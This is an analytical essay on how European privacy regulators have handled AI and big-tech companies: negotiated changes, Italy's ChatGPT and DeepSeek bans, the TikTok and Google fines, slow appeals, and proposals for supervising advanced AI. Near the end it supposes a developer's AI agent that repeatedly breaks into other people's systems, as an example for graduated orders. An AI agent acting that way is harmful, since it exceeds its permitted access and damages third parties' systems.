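The social network X was less cooperative. It had been training its AI model, Grok, on European users' public posts since 7 May 2024. In August, after what the DPC called extensive engagement, it applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which it had never used before. This section lets the court suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when there is an urgent need to protect people.

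On 8 August X gave the court an undertaking to suspend the use of the posts for training. The judge noted that month that X seemed to accept the need for extra safeguards but had not put them in place until months after it began using the data (Data Protection Commission, 2024). On 4 September X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently, and the court struck out the case.

The undertaking was fairly narrow. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), it covered data in posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) described it more broadly, as a temporary halt to training any of X's AI systems on European users' data. The DPC did not announce any requirement for X to delete models already trained on the posts.

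The court case produced a result within days, but X had already been using the posts for almost three months. The case did not settle whether the training was legal. In April 2025 the DPC began a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train AI.

The DPC later entered its AI work in the innovation category of an international privacy award. In its entry, *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (Data Protection Commission, 2025), it claimed to have used powers up to "obtaining court orders to cease processing relating to AI". Its announcements about X, however, describe an undertaking, which the company gave without the court deciding the case. The difference has little practical effect, since breaking an undertaking to a court can be contempt, but it shows why the authority's own account needs checking.

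### AI agents and private messages

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced its most substantial result so far. After several weeks of talks, several technology companies had dropped plans to train their models on private messages that their AI agents, or similar personalised tools, could read (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026).

If someone lets an agent read their email, it also reads messages from friends, patients or colleagues. These people probably don't know about the agent, so they can't opt out. The DPC told the companies that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and threatened further action if they broke their commitments.

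The result is weaker for especially sensitive data, such as health records. Several companies promised not to train on such data, but the talks were still going on. The commitments cover only what a company does with private messages after its agents have read them, and don't stop agents from reading them to do their job.

The DPC did not name the companies or publish the commitments. A user therefore can't tell whether their agent's developer made one, and a researcher who found evidence of such training wouldn't know whether the training broke a promise. By contrast, Britain's ICO secured commitments in October from ten companies whose names are public. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI promised better transparency, stronger user rights and more rigorous assessments of their safeguards, according to SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog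 secures AI company commitments on data protection*. These promises are vaguer than the Irish ones.

### Italy's bans on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The Garante acted much faster than the DPC, partly because it didn't have to go to court first. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' data, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

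By then OpenAI had published a new privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training, and introduced an age check. The check was weak, since existing users only had to confirm that they were old enough. Still, the Garante got these changes in four weeks, and they did not depend on its later fine, which a court annulled.

The ban was less effective at keeping Italians away from ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. It found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, and that the use of tools for getting around blocks rose. Some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, but many people clearly found a way to keep using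 it.

That didn't matter much, because OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back and was willing to change the product to get them. But when the Garante asked the companies behind DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, on 28 January 2025 what data they collected and where they stored it, they answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

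DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but at first people could still use the website, or the app if they had installed it. The ban was still in place in March 2026. Christakis describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market, though nobody seems to have published figures on how many Italians still use it. DeepSeek does deal with some other authorities. It was one of the ten companies that made commitments to the ICO, and the DPC lists it among the companies whose AI the DPC has supervised.

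DeepSeek had also released the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so anyone could run the model on their own computer. This is hardly a problem for a privacy authority, since a copy on someone's laptop in Milan sends no data to China. It would be much more serious for a supervisor worried about what a model can do, because a ban on the developer's service would leave the dangerous abilities available to everyone who had downloaded the weights.

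### Does engagement work?

Most of the evidence that a regulator can change or stop a product without a fine comes from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). By June 2025 the DPC had made 97 recommendations to companies about AI products that had not yet launched, but in its award entry it did not say how many the companies had accepted. Its published cases are ones in which the company cooperated or the DPC took visible action. They would not include a product that a company launched against the DPC's advice without a public dispute.

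It is also hard to know what would have happened without the DPC. OpenAI might have improved its help pages anyway. A company that expects to negotiate can propose more than it wants so that it has something to give up. Nobody has shown that the companies did this with private messages, but an outsider who sees only the final concession can't rule it out.

The evidence for the larger changes is better. Meta's pause was public and lasted most of a year, and X made its promise to a judge. Christakis complains that the authorities have produced plenty of guidance and almost no formal enforcement, but he credits both the DPC's engagement and the Garante's temporary ban with changing how AI companies operate in Europe.

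Christakis mainly objects that negotiated changes don't set a precedent. Every company can learn what the law requires from a formal decision, and a court can correct the decision if it is wrong, whereas a private recommendation helps only the company that receives it. Opinion 28/2024 partly addresses this objection because it applies the same criteria to all developers, but it leaves authorities to decide most questions case by case.

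People also mistake the end of an engagement for approval. Agence Europe ran the headline *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025), and Barczentewicz read the DPC's statement as a sign that it didn't object to Meta's plan. The DPC insists that it has "not approved or found compliant" either Meta's or LinkedIn's training, but it also decided that no further intervention was necessary for the time being in LinkedIn's case. LinkedIn could therefore go ahead with little fear of the DPC, and the DPC avoided a formal decision that it would have to defend.

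The other authorities can formally object to a draft decision but not to a recommendation. The DPC asked for their views on Meta, but it could choose what to do with those views.

The DPC replies that engagement prevents harm, whereas an inquiry deals with it afterwards. It also argues that companies get clearer advice because the opinion commits all the authorities to a common approach, and that the DPC has shown it will go to court when talks fail. Inquiries are slow, which supports its case. In April 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to fix its data transfers to China within six months or suspend them. In November the High Court put both orders on hold until TikTok's appeal is over.

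Engagement probably works for changes that cost a company little, and sometimes for more expensive ones when the authority can credibly threaten to stop the product. There is much less reason to trust it after launch. Recommendations and ordinary promises aren't legally binding in themselves, so if a company goes back on one, the DPC has to start a new case and prove a breach of the GDPR.

### What an AI supervisor would need

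The DPC had five months to look at ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI told it early, but X had been training on users' posts for three months before the DPC got to court. A supervisor of advanced AI shouldn't have to depend on goodwill or the news to learn what a developer is doing. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming, but not what the developer plans to do with it. Under the code of practice, a detailed model report isn't due until about the time the model goes on the market, which leaves little time to negotiate. A better rule would require a short description of the model and its planned safeguards 60 days before release, with test results to follow as they become available.

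A supervisor should be able to postpone a release once, for up to 30 days, if it gives written reasons and the developer can go to court quickly. Meta's pause was useful because the DPC and the EDPB could work out their position before the training began. The Commission's interim measures require an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, but early in a review a supervisor may know only that the developer hasn't answered an important question.

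Suppose a new model would earn its developer €200 million a year in the EU. A 30-day delay would then cost about €16 million, far more than California's maximum fine for a violation. Most developers would rather answer the supervisor's question than accept that delay. But the supervisor could also use the threat of delay to extract concessions that the law doesn't require, so it should publish its reasons each time. The power to delay shouldn't apply to urgent security fixes.

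On commitments, the AI Act already improves on the Irish system. Under Article 93, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands restrictions on a model. If the developer offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The Commission should then publish the developer's name, the exact commitment, the date it takes effect, and how compliance will be checked.

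A useful commitment on private messages might read: "We will not train any model on text that our agents read in users' email or messaging accounts. This applies to all our products in the EU from 1 January 2027, and we will give the supervisor 60 days' notice before we change it." The developer would also record the source of each training dataset, and the supervisor would check a sample twice a year. The supervisor could keep security details confidential while leaving the commitment public.

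Each year, the supervisor should also publish the number of plans it reviewed, the numbers that companies dropped, delayed, changed or launched unchanged, and the number of follow-up reports that arrived late. The figures for 180 products would fit in one small spreadsheet and would answer most of the questions that the DPC's account leaves open.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) could act before Meta had a new product to sell because the GDPR applies as soon as a company uses personal data. The AI Act's main safety duties start only once a model is on the market. The law should therefore also require developers to notify the regulator before they give a new model access to the internet or let it work on the company's own code with little supervision. The regulator should also be able to delay either step.

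The supervisor has to act before a downloadable model is released. After release, it can order the developer to take down the official copy and ask hosting sites and cloud companies to remove others, but it can't recall the copies on private computers. If the developer later discovers a serious fault, it can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore give the supervisor longer notice than one that keeps them on its own servers.

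## Investigating and fining large companies

If a company won't change a product, or has already broken the law, the authority can open a formal inquiry that may end in a fine. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by January 2026, and companies had paid about €20 million of that. In two of Europe's largest cases, judges agreed this year that the company had broken the law but sent the fine or the orders back to the authority.

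### The TikTok case, stage by stage

In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for giving staff in China access to European users' data without proper safeguards. The case has gone through nearly every possible stage of a large GDPR case.

| Stage | What happens | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The DPC tells the company what it will examine | 14 September 2021 |
| Evidence | The company answers questions and comments on provisional findings | 2021 to early 2025 |
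| Draft decision | The DPC sends a draft to the other authorities concerned | February 2025 |
| Objections | The others have four weeks to object | They agreed with the draft |
| Final decision | The DPC adopts its findings, orders and fines | 30 April 2025 |
| Appeal | The company has 28 days to go to court | High Court rulings in June 2026 |
| Confirmation | A court must confirm the fine before the DPC can collect it | Has to wait for the appeal |
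| Collection | The money goes to the Irish treasury | Unpaid in September 2026 |

The inquiry's opening date comes from *2025 IEHC 619* (Mulcahy, 2025), a High Court judgment in the case. The inquiry grew out of routine supervision. TikTok had told the DPC that employees in China could remotely open data stored elsewhere, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a law firm briefing. Under the GDPR, that counts as sending the data to China, and a company may do it only if the data get essentially the same protection there as in the EU.

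The DPC found that TikTok had failed to verify and demonstrate such protection. It also found that for more than two years, until December 2022, TikTok had not properly told users about the transfers. The two fines were €485 million and €45 million, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025). The DPC also ordered TikTok to make the transfers lawful within six months or suspend them.

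TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to suspend both orders until the appeal was decided. It argued that obeying them would mean moving thousands of staff, spending billions of dollars and giving users a worse service, and that it could not undo any of this if it later won. The DPC replied that waiting put users' fundamental rights at risk. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that Mr Justice Mulcahy found TikTok's evidence of loss "robust" and the possible harm to rights "far from certain". In November 2025 he suspended the orders, on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers and did what it reasonably could to get its appeal heard quickly.

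The DPC appealed the suspension to the Supreme Court and lost on 30 April 2026, exactly a year after its decision (Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok*). The court set out a seven-part test for suspension requests, which starts from a strong presumption that a regulator's decision is valid and should take effect, according to Matheson's *Raising the bar*. Despite this presumption, TikTok, which put its possible losses at more than €1 billion, kept its suspension.

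In June 2026 the High Court decided the main appeal and rejected most of TikTok's 11 grounds. It held that companies must adequately assess the risk of sending data abroad, rejecting TikTok's argument that they only need to satisfy themselves that the data will be safe. It also held that an authority may check whether the assessment "in fact demonstrates what it purports to demonstrate". The DPC could rely on a gap in TikTok's study of Chinese law without carrying out its own.

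If courts interpret AI laws in line with that part of the judgment, a supervisor could act against a developer for an inadequate risk assessment without first proving that the model is dangerous. Such proof may be impossible to obtain.

The court cancelled the orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. Arthur Cox explains that the court found two errors. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted, and it had concluded, without saying why, that TikTok's newer privacy measures, known as Project Clover, did not justify a different order. Neither error affected the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but either might have affected the choice of orders.

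TikTok can keep sending the data to China while the DPC reconsiders its ban on the transfers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. At the end of June the DPC said only that it would decide on new sanctions "in the coming period", according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). Stanciuc reported that the €530 million fine still stood, but it is too early to treat that amount as final because the High Court dealt with the fines in a separate judgment dated the same day as his report, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026).

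### How much companies have paid

European authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper. Ireland accounted for €4.04 billion, France for €1.1 billion and Luxembourg for €747 million, nearly all of it from one fine on Amazon. Nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology companies. These figures are the amounts announced, and courts have since cancelled some of the fines. Without the Amazon fine, the total would be about €6.4 billion.

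The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* reports the amounts paid, based on figures released under Ireland's freedom of information law.

| Year of fine | Imposed | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
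| 2025 | €531 million | €125,000 |

The last column adds up to €19.4 million, or about 0.5% of the total imposed. Almost 90% of the €19.4 million seems to be a single €17 million fine, which Meta paid in 2022.

Companies have appealed 13 of the 15 decisions that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has made against large platforms, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*. The two they didn't appeal were fines of €17 million on Meta and €450,000 on Twitter. WhatsApp appealed a fine of €5.5 million, so the size of the fine isn't the only reason companies appeal.

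Under Irish law, the DPC can't collect a fine until the court has heard the appeal. At a discount rate of 8% and with no court-ordered interest, keeping €4.02 billion for another year is worth about €320 million to the companies, or 11 times the DPC's annual budget.

Even an uncontested fine can take months to collect. The DPC fined the City of Dublin Education and Training Board for reporting a breach late. The board accepted every finding and apologised, and in return the DPC reduced the fine substantially. The DPC still had to ask a court to confirm the €125,000, and the court's order came six months after the decision. This fine was the only one the DPC collected in 2025.

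The DPC says that none of its fines is uncollectable, and it may be right. The 0.5% collection rate is low mostly because appeals are still pending, so it doesn't measure how many fines will survive them.

### Google's €403 million fine

On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced that it had fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. The Commission found that Google had used the data unlawfully and unfairly in two features, kept the data too long, and failed to explain three features properly to users. It gave Google six months to comply.

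The DPC opened this inquiry in February 2020, after complaints from consumer groups, and examined only Google's conduct up to 4 February of that year. The decision came more than six and a half years after the last day the inquiry covered. Google had already made several changes to how it processes users' data before the decision, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

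Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over location data privacy violations. The fine was the commission's fourth-largest, and three other inquiries into Google were still open (Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026)).

Google went to court in November to challenge a €403 million fine from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) over its processing of user location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). A week later, The Irish Times reported that Tinder was contesting a DPC decision of 13 October to fine it €11 million (*Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026). By the time of the Google decision, the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google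 to pay*, 2026).

The DPC issued ten final decisions in 2025 and ended the year with 87 inquiries open. At that rate, it would take almost nine years to decide the open inquiries, although some may end without a formal decision. Only four of the ten decisions came from large-scale inquiries. Three of those concerned Irish public bodies, and one concerned a technology giant, TikTok.

Cases can stall after the evidence has been gathered. In October 2019, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Its staff finished their reports on the facts in March 2021, but it did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. An authority that wants to speed up its cases should first measure how long files wait between stages.

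### Appeals about how to appeal

The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 for analysing its users' behaviour and targeting adverts at them without a valid legal basis. LinkedIn appealed the following month. Two years later, the courts have still not considered whether the DPC was right.

The Irish courts are still deciding what kind of appeal LinkedIn can bring against the Data Protection Commission (DPC). Irish law has one section on appeals against fines and another on appeals against other parts of a decision, and it is unclear whether a company can bring its whole appeal under the first. The parties also disagree about how closely judges should review the DPC's reasoning, and whether a company can bring evidence it never showed the DPC. The High Court heard three days of argument on these questions in December 2025. In October 2026 the questions were going to the Supreme Court,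 according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

Lawmakers could have answered these questions in a few sentences when they wrote the Data Protection Act in 2018. Instead, the first companies with enough money at stake are litigating them, and other appeals may depend on the answers.

Because companies don't have to pay while an appeal is pending, they have little reason to hurry. Meta asked the High Court to postpone one of its own appeals until EU judges had decided a case about WhatsApp. The High Court agreed, but in May 2025 the Court of Appeal reversed this, holding that courts should use the power to pause a case sparingly. In December 2025 Meta also went to court over a preliminary draft decision by the DPC.

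In 2021 the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million, after the EDPB had required a higher figure than the DPC first proposed. WhatsApp appealed against the DPC's decision in Ireland and also challenged the EDPB's ruling directly before the EU's General Court. The General Court refused to hear that challenge in 2022 because it held that only the Irish decision directly affected the company. In early 2026 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed and sent the case back to the General Court, which now has to consider whether the EDPB was right.

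Letting companies challenge the EDPB's ruling in court is fair, because the ruling binds the DPC and can greatly increase a fine. But it also lets a company fight the same case in both Dublin and Luxembourg, and the DPC has said that many of its unpaid fines depend on the WhatsApp litigation.

In the TikTok case, the other authorities agreed with the DPC's draft, so the EDPB had no dispute to settle. That agreement and TikTok's promise to seek a quick hearing probably helped the High Court rule within 14 months. A lead authority may do better to compromise with its peers than to end up with a higher fine that two sets of judges have to review.

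### Why courts cancel fines

Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 for targeting adverts at people without valid consent. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, but Amazon appealed again and got it annulled a year later. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The authority can now reassess the case.

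An authority can impose a GDPR fine only if it establishes fault, meaning that the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice confirmed this only in December 2023, more than two years after the Luxembourg authority fined Amazon. Even without that ruling, the authority could have explained, probably in a few pages, why a company with Amazon's lawyers should have known it was breaking the law.

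The Rome court annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine in the same month, and its decision depended on which authority was responsible. In the Amazon and TikTok cases, by contrast, the authorities pursued the right company and applied largely the right law, but failed to explain their choice of sanction. Investigators spend most of their time proving the breach, and after years on a case they may think the need for a fine is obvious.

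The EDPB is now trying to make authorities more careful. Its draft guidelines on when to impose a fine, which DataAgenda summarises, set out five steps:

1. Does the GDPR allow a fine for this breach?
2. Can the authority hold this company liable?
3. Was the company at fault? Negligence is enough, and it covers a breach that the company should have recognised.
4. Was the breach minor? If so, a reprimand is usually enough. If not, there is a strong presumption in favour of a fine.
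5. Would the fine be effective, proportionate and dissuasive?

Under the draft, a company can't claim to have misunderstood the law if the EDPB had published guidelines on the question. It gets no credit for a clean record or for cooperation that the law already requires, though fixing the problem before an investigation starts may count in its favour. An AI supervisor could use the same approach. Publishing clear guidance early would make it much harder for a developer to argue later that it couldn't have known what the law required.

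### The new deadlines

From April 2027, a new EU regulation on cross-border GDPR cases will give the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision. The authority can take up to 12 months more in complex cases. A lighter procedure for simple cases has a limit of 12 months.

Even with the full extension, the DPC would have had to produce its TikTok draft by December 2023, 14 months earlier than it did. The Google draft would have been due in May 2022.

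These limits are clearly better than none, but they apply to the authority, not the courts, where LinkedIn's case has already spent two years. They could also make decisions worse, because an official with three weeks left will be tempted to refuse another expert report, which is one of the mistakes that lost the DPC its orders against TikTok. A supervisor can reduce this risk by opening narrower cases. Establishing within 15 months whether a company told users about transfers to China is much easier than settling everything about how it protects their data.

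### What a delayed fine is worth

A fine is supposed to make it more expensive to break the law than to obey it. Suppose a company receives a fine of €530 million, has a 40% chance of getting it cancelled, and won't have to pay for five years. If the company discounts future costs at 8% a year, the fine costs it this much today:

€530 million × 0.6 ÷ 1.08⁵ = about €216 million

The 60% chance of survival and the five years are assumptions, but neither is extreme given the record so far. Varying them helps show what matters most.

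| Assumptions | Cost to the company today |
|---|---|
| It pays at once and does not appeal | €530 million |
| 60% chance of survival, payment in five years | €216 million |
| 60% chance of survival, payment in two and a half years | €262 million |
| 90% chance of survival, payment in five years | €325 million |
| 60% chance of survival, payment now, refund with 8% interest if it wins | €318 million |

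Halving the delay adds €46 million to the deterrent. Raising the chance that the fine survives appeal from 60% to 90% adds €108 million, so under these assumptions an authority gains more from a better decision than from a faster appeal. Requiring the company to pay before the appeal is decided adds almost as much, €102 million, and this gain doesn't depend on the quality of the decision.

The figure is even lower for a company deciding whether to break the law. If it expects a 50% chance that the authority will ever fine it, and thinks the authority would take four years to decide, the €216 million falls to about €80 million. Any practice that earns more than that would be profitable even after the expected fine.

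Besides fines, companies face legal fees, bad publicity and demands on executives' time, and people can sue them for compensation. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that claimants can seek compensation for feelings such as fear or annoyance if they can prove them. But according to DLA Piper, Ireland's Supreme Court has said that the scope for significant awards for distress is "very, very modest". These claims therefore probably add little to what companies pay unless large groups sue together.

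### Do fines or orders change what companies do?

The clearest examples of orders that worked come from small cases. In November 2024 the DPC temporarily banned Sligo County Council from using some of its security and number-plate cameras, ordered it to fix other problems, and fined it €29,500. DPC staff visited the camera sites and control rooms in June 2025 and found new signs, a digital map of the cameras and better security. By September 2025 the DPC had confirmed that the council had complied.

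The DPC fined Maynooth University €40,000 after a breach of staff email accounts. Within about two months, the university reported its new security measures, which included a second login step, and the DPC accepted them. In both cases the order stated what had to change, the organisation didn't resist, and someone checked the result. The fines were probably too small to be the main reason the organisations complied.

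It is harder to tell what caused a change at a large company. TikTok rewrote its privacy policy in December 2022 to tell European users about access to their data from China, 15 months into the inquiry and more than two years before the fine. Google also changed its practices before its fine. The inquiries may well have prompted both changes, but a company facing bad press and other regulators has several reasons to act. There seems to be no study comparing fined companies with similar ones that weren't fined.

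TikTok's litigation also suggests that companies can fear an order to stop more than a fine. TikTok told the courts that stopping the transfers would cost it more than €1 billion, about twice the fine. It was in court over the orders for four days in October 2025, months before the main appeal, and then again in the Supreme Court. An order to stop also takes effect on a set date, whereas a company doesn't have to pay an Irish fine until the appeals end.

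The biggest order was never tested. In May 2023, the DPC fined Meta a record €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend transfers of European users' data to the United States within about five months. In July, before that deadline, the European Commission approved a new legal framework for such transfers, so Meta could continue them.

Early orders and negotiated changes have a better record than fines with large AI companies. Italy's temporary ban led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks, and the Cross-Border Data Forum credits the European investigations with pushing OpenAI to open an EU office and appoint a data protection officer. No change of that size is known to have resulted from a GDPR fine on an AI developer so far.

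### Too weak or too unpredictable?

Privacy campaigners think enforcement has been far too weak. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has long described Ireland as the bottleneck for GDPR cases against large technology companies, and noyb has made similar complaints. The slow pace of these cases, most obviously Google's, supports their criticism. They can also point out that the DPC did not want to fine Meta at all for transferring data to the US, and issued the largest GDPR fine ever only because the EDPB instructed it to.

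Noyb sued the DPC for failing to investigate additional issues in noyb's complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but withdrew the case in January 2025 and paid part of the DPC's costs.

Companies complain of the opposite problem, and the same Meta case supports them too. Meta had relied on standard contract clauses that the European Commission had written. The DPC decided that these clauses could not make up for American surveillance law, and that Meta had no additional measures that did. A company can't fix that problem by rewriting its contracts. Meta's expected fine then rose from nothing to €1.2 billion because other authorities disagreed with the DPC. TikTok calls its own fine "penal" and is also challenging the Irish law behind it.

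Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, does not favor lax enforcement and considered OpenAI's underlying breaches hard to dispute. But he too questioned whether the company's €15 million fine was proportionate, since it was three-quarters of Clearview AI's €20 million fine for building a facial recognition database from people's online photos.

The campaigners have the better argument about speed, and the companies about predictability. It is less clear that the fines were too large, since Meta's €1.2 billion fine was about 1% of its 2022 revenue and the GDPR's ceiling is 4%. Companies could reasonably ask for a published method that lets them estimate a fine to within a factor of two or three, and for a lead authority whose draft decisions are a reliable guide to the final ones. Campaigners might also prefer smaller fines that companies pay to larger ones that are contested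 in court for six years.

### What AI fines would need

**Deadlines should suit how quickly AI products change.** The DPC's inquiry into how X trained its Grok models opened in April 2025 and was still gathering information at the end of that year. X kept releasing new models, and by early 2026 the DPC had five large-scale inquiries into the company open, according to The Irish Times. An AI supervisor should give itself perhaps six months to settle simple questions, such as whether a developer reported an incident on time or followed its own safety framework. Harder questions about what a model can do could take 15 months, as long as the supervisor can restrict the model in the meantime. Courts need a timetable too. Lawmakers could require a first hearing within three months and settle in advance which court hears the case, how closely it reviews the decision, and whether the company can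 bring new evidence.

A supervisor of advanced AI needs to issue interim orders that a judge will keep in force. TikTok got the Irish Data Protection Commission's order suspended because it could put a figure on its losses, while the regulator could only describe a possible harm to people's rights. An AI supervisor would find it even harder to prove its case, since the disaster it fears wouldn't have happened yet. It should collect evidence of danger, including test results and near misses, before it issues an order, and be ready to explain what a month's delay would risk.

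A narrower order is also easier to defend in court. If a developer's agent keeps breaking into other people's systems, the supervisor could first order the developer to cut the agent's access to the open internet, then to stop signing up new customers, and to withdraw the product only if neither works. The earlier steps do less harm to the developer's business, so a judge has less reason to suspend them. If a judge does suspend an order, the supervisor should ask for conditions, as in the TikTok case. These could include weekly incident reports.

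The AI Office starts from a stronger position than the DPC because companies challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, where an appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision and a purely financial loss is rarely enough to get a suspension. The Irish Supreme Court, by contrast, applied a test from national law.

A decision to fine a company should give reasons for the sanction as well as the breach. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, so the Commission has to address whether the company was at fault, the question on which the Amazon fine was overturned. Before adopting a decision, the supervisor could ask two lawyers who have not worked on the case to look for weaknesses in it. They would check that the decision answers every expert report the company submitted, explains why the company was at fault, and says why a milder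 order wouldn't be enough. If this takes two people a month and prevents even one case in ten from going back for another year, it is well worth the time. The decision should also keep the findings, the orders and the fine separate, so that a court can cancel one and leave the others in place.

EU competition law offers a better model than the GDPR for securing payment during an appeal. The Commission fined Google over its Android operating system in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal only in July 2026, leaving a fine of €4.1 billion (The Irish Times' *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026)). That was no faster than the Irish cases. But under EU budget rules, a company that appeals against a Commission fine has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so it can't keep the money for free or run out of it before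 the case ends. The same rules cover fines under the AI Act.

For a developer with €10 billion in revenue, the AI Act's maximum fine for a model provider is €300 million. If the fine has a 60% chance of surviving appeal and is paid after five years, as in Ireland, its expected cost today is about €122 million, or four and a half days' revenue. If the developer has to pay at once and is refunded with interest if it wins, the expected cost rises to €180 million, or six and a half days' revenue. Immediate payment is a stronger deterrent, but a company that expects to gain a month's lead over its competitors by skipping a safety test might still take the risk. An order delaying the release by a month is likely to deter a frontier developer more than the fine.
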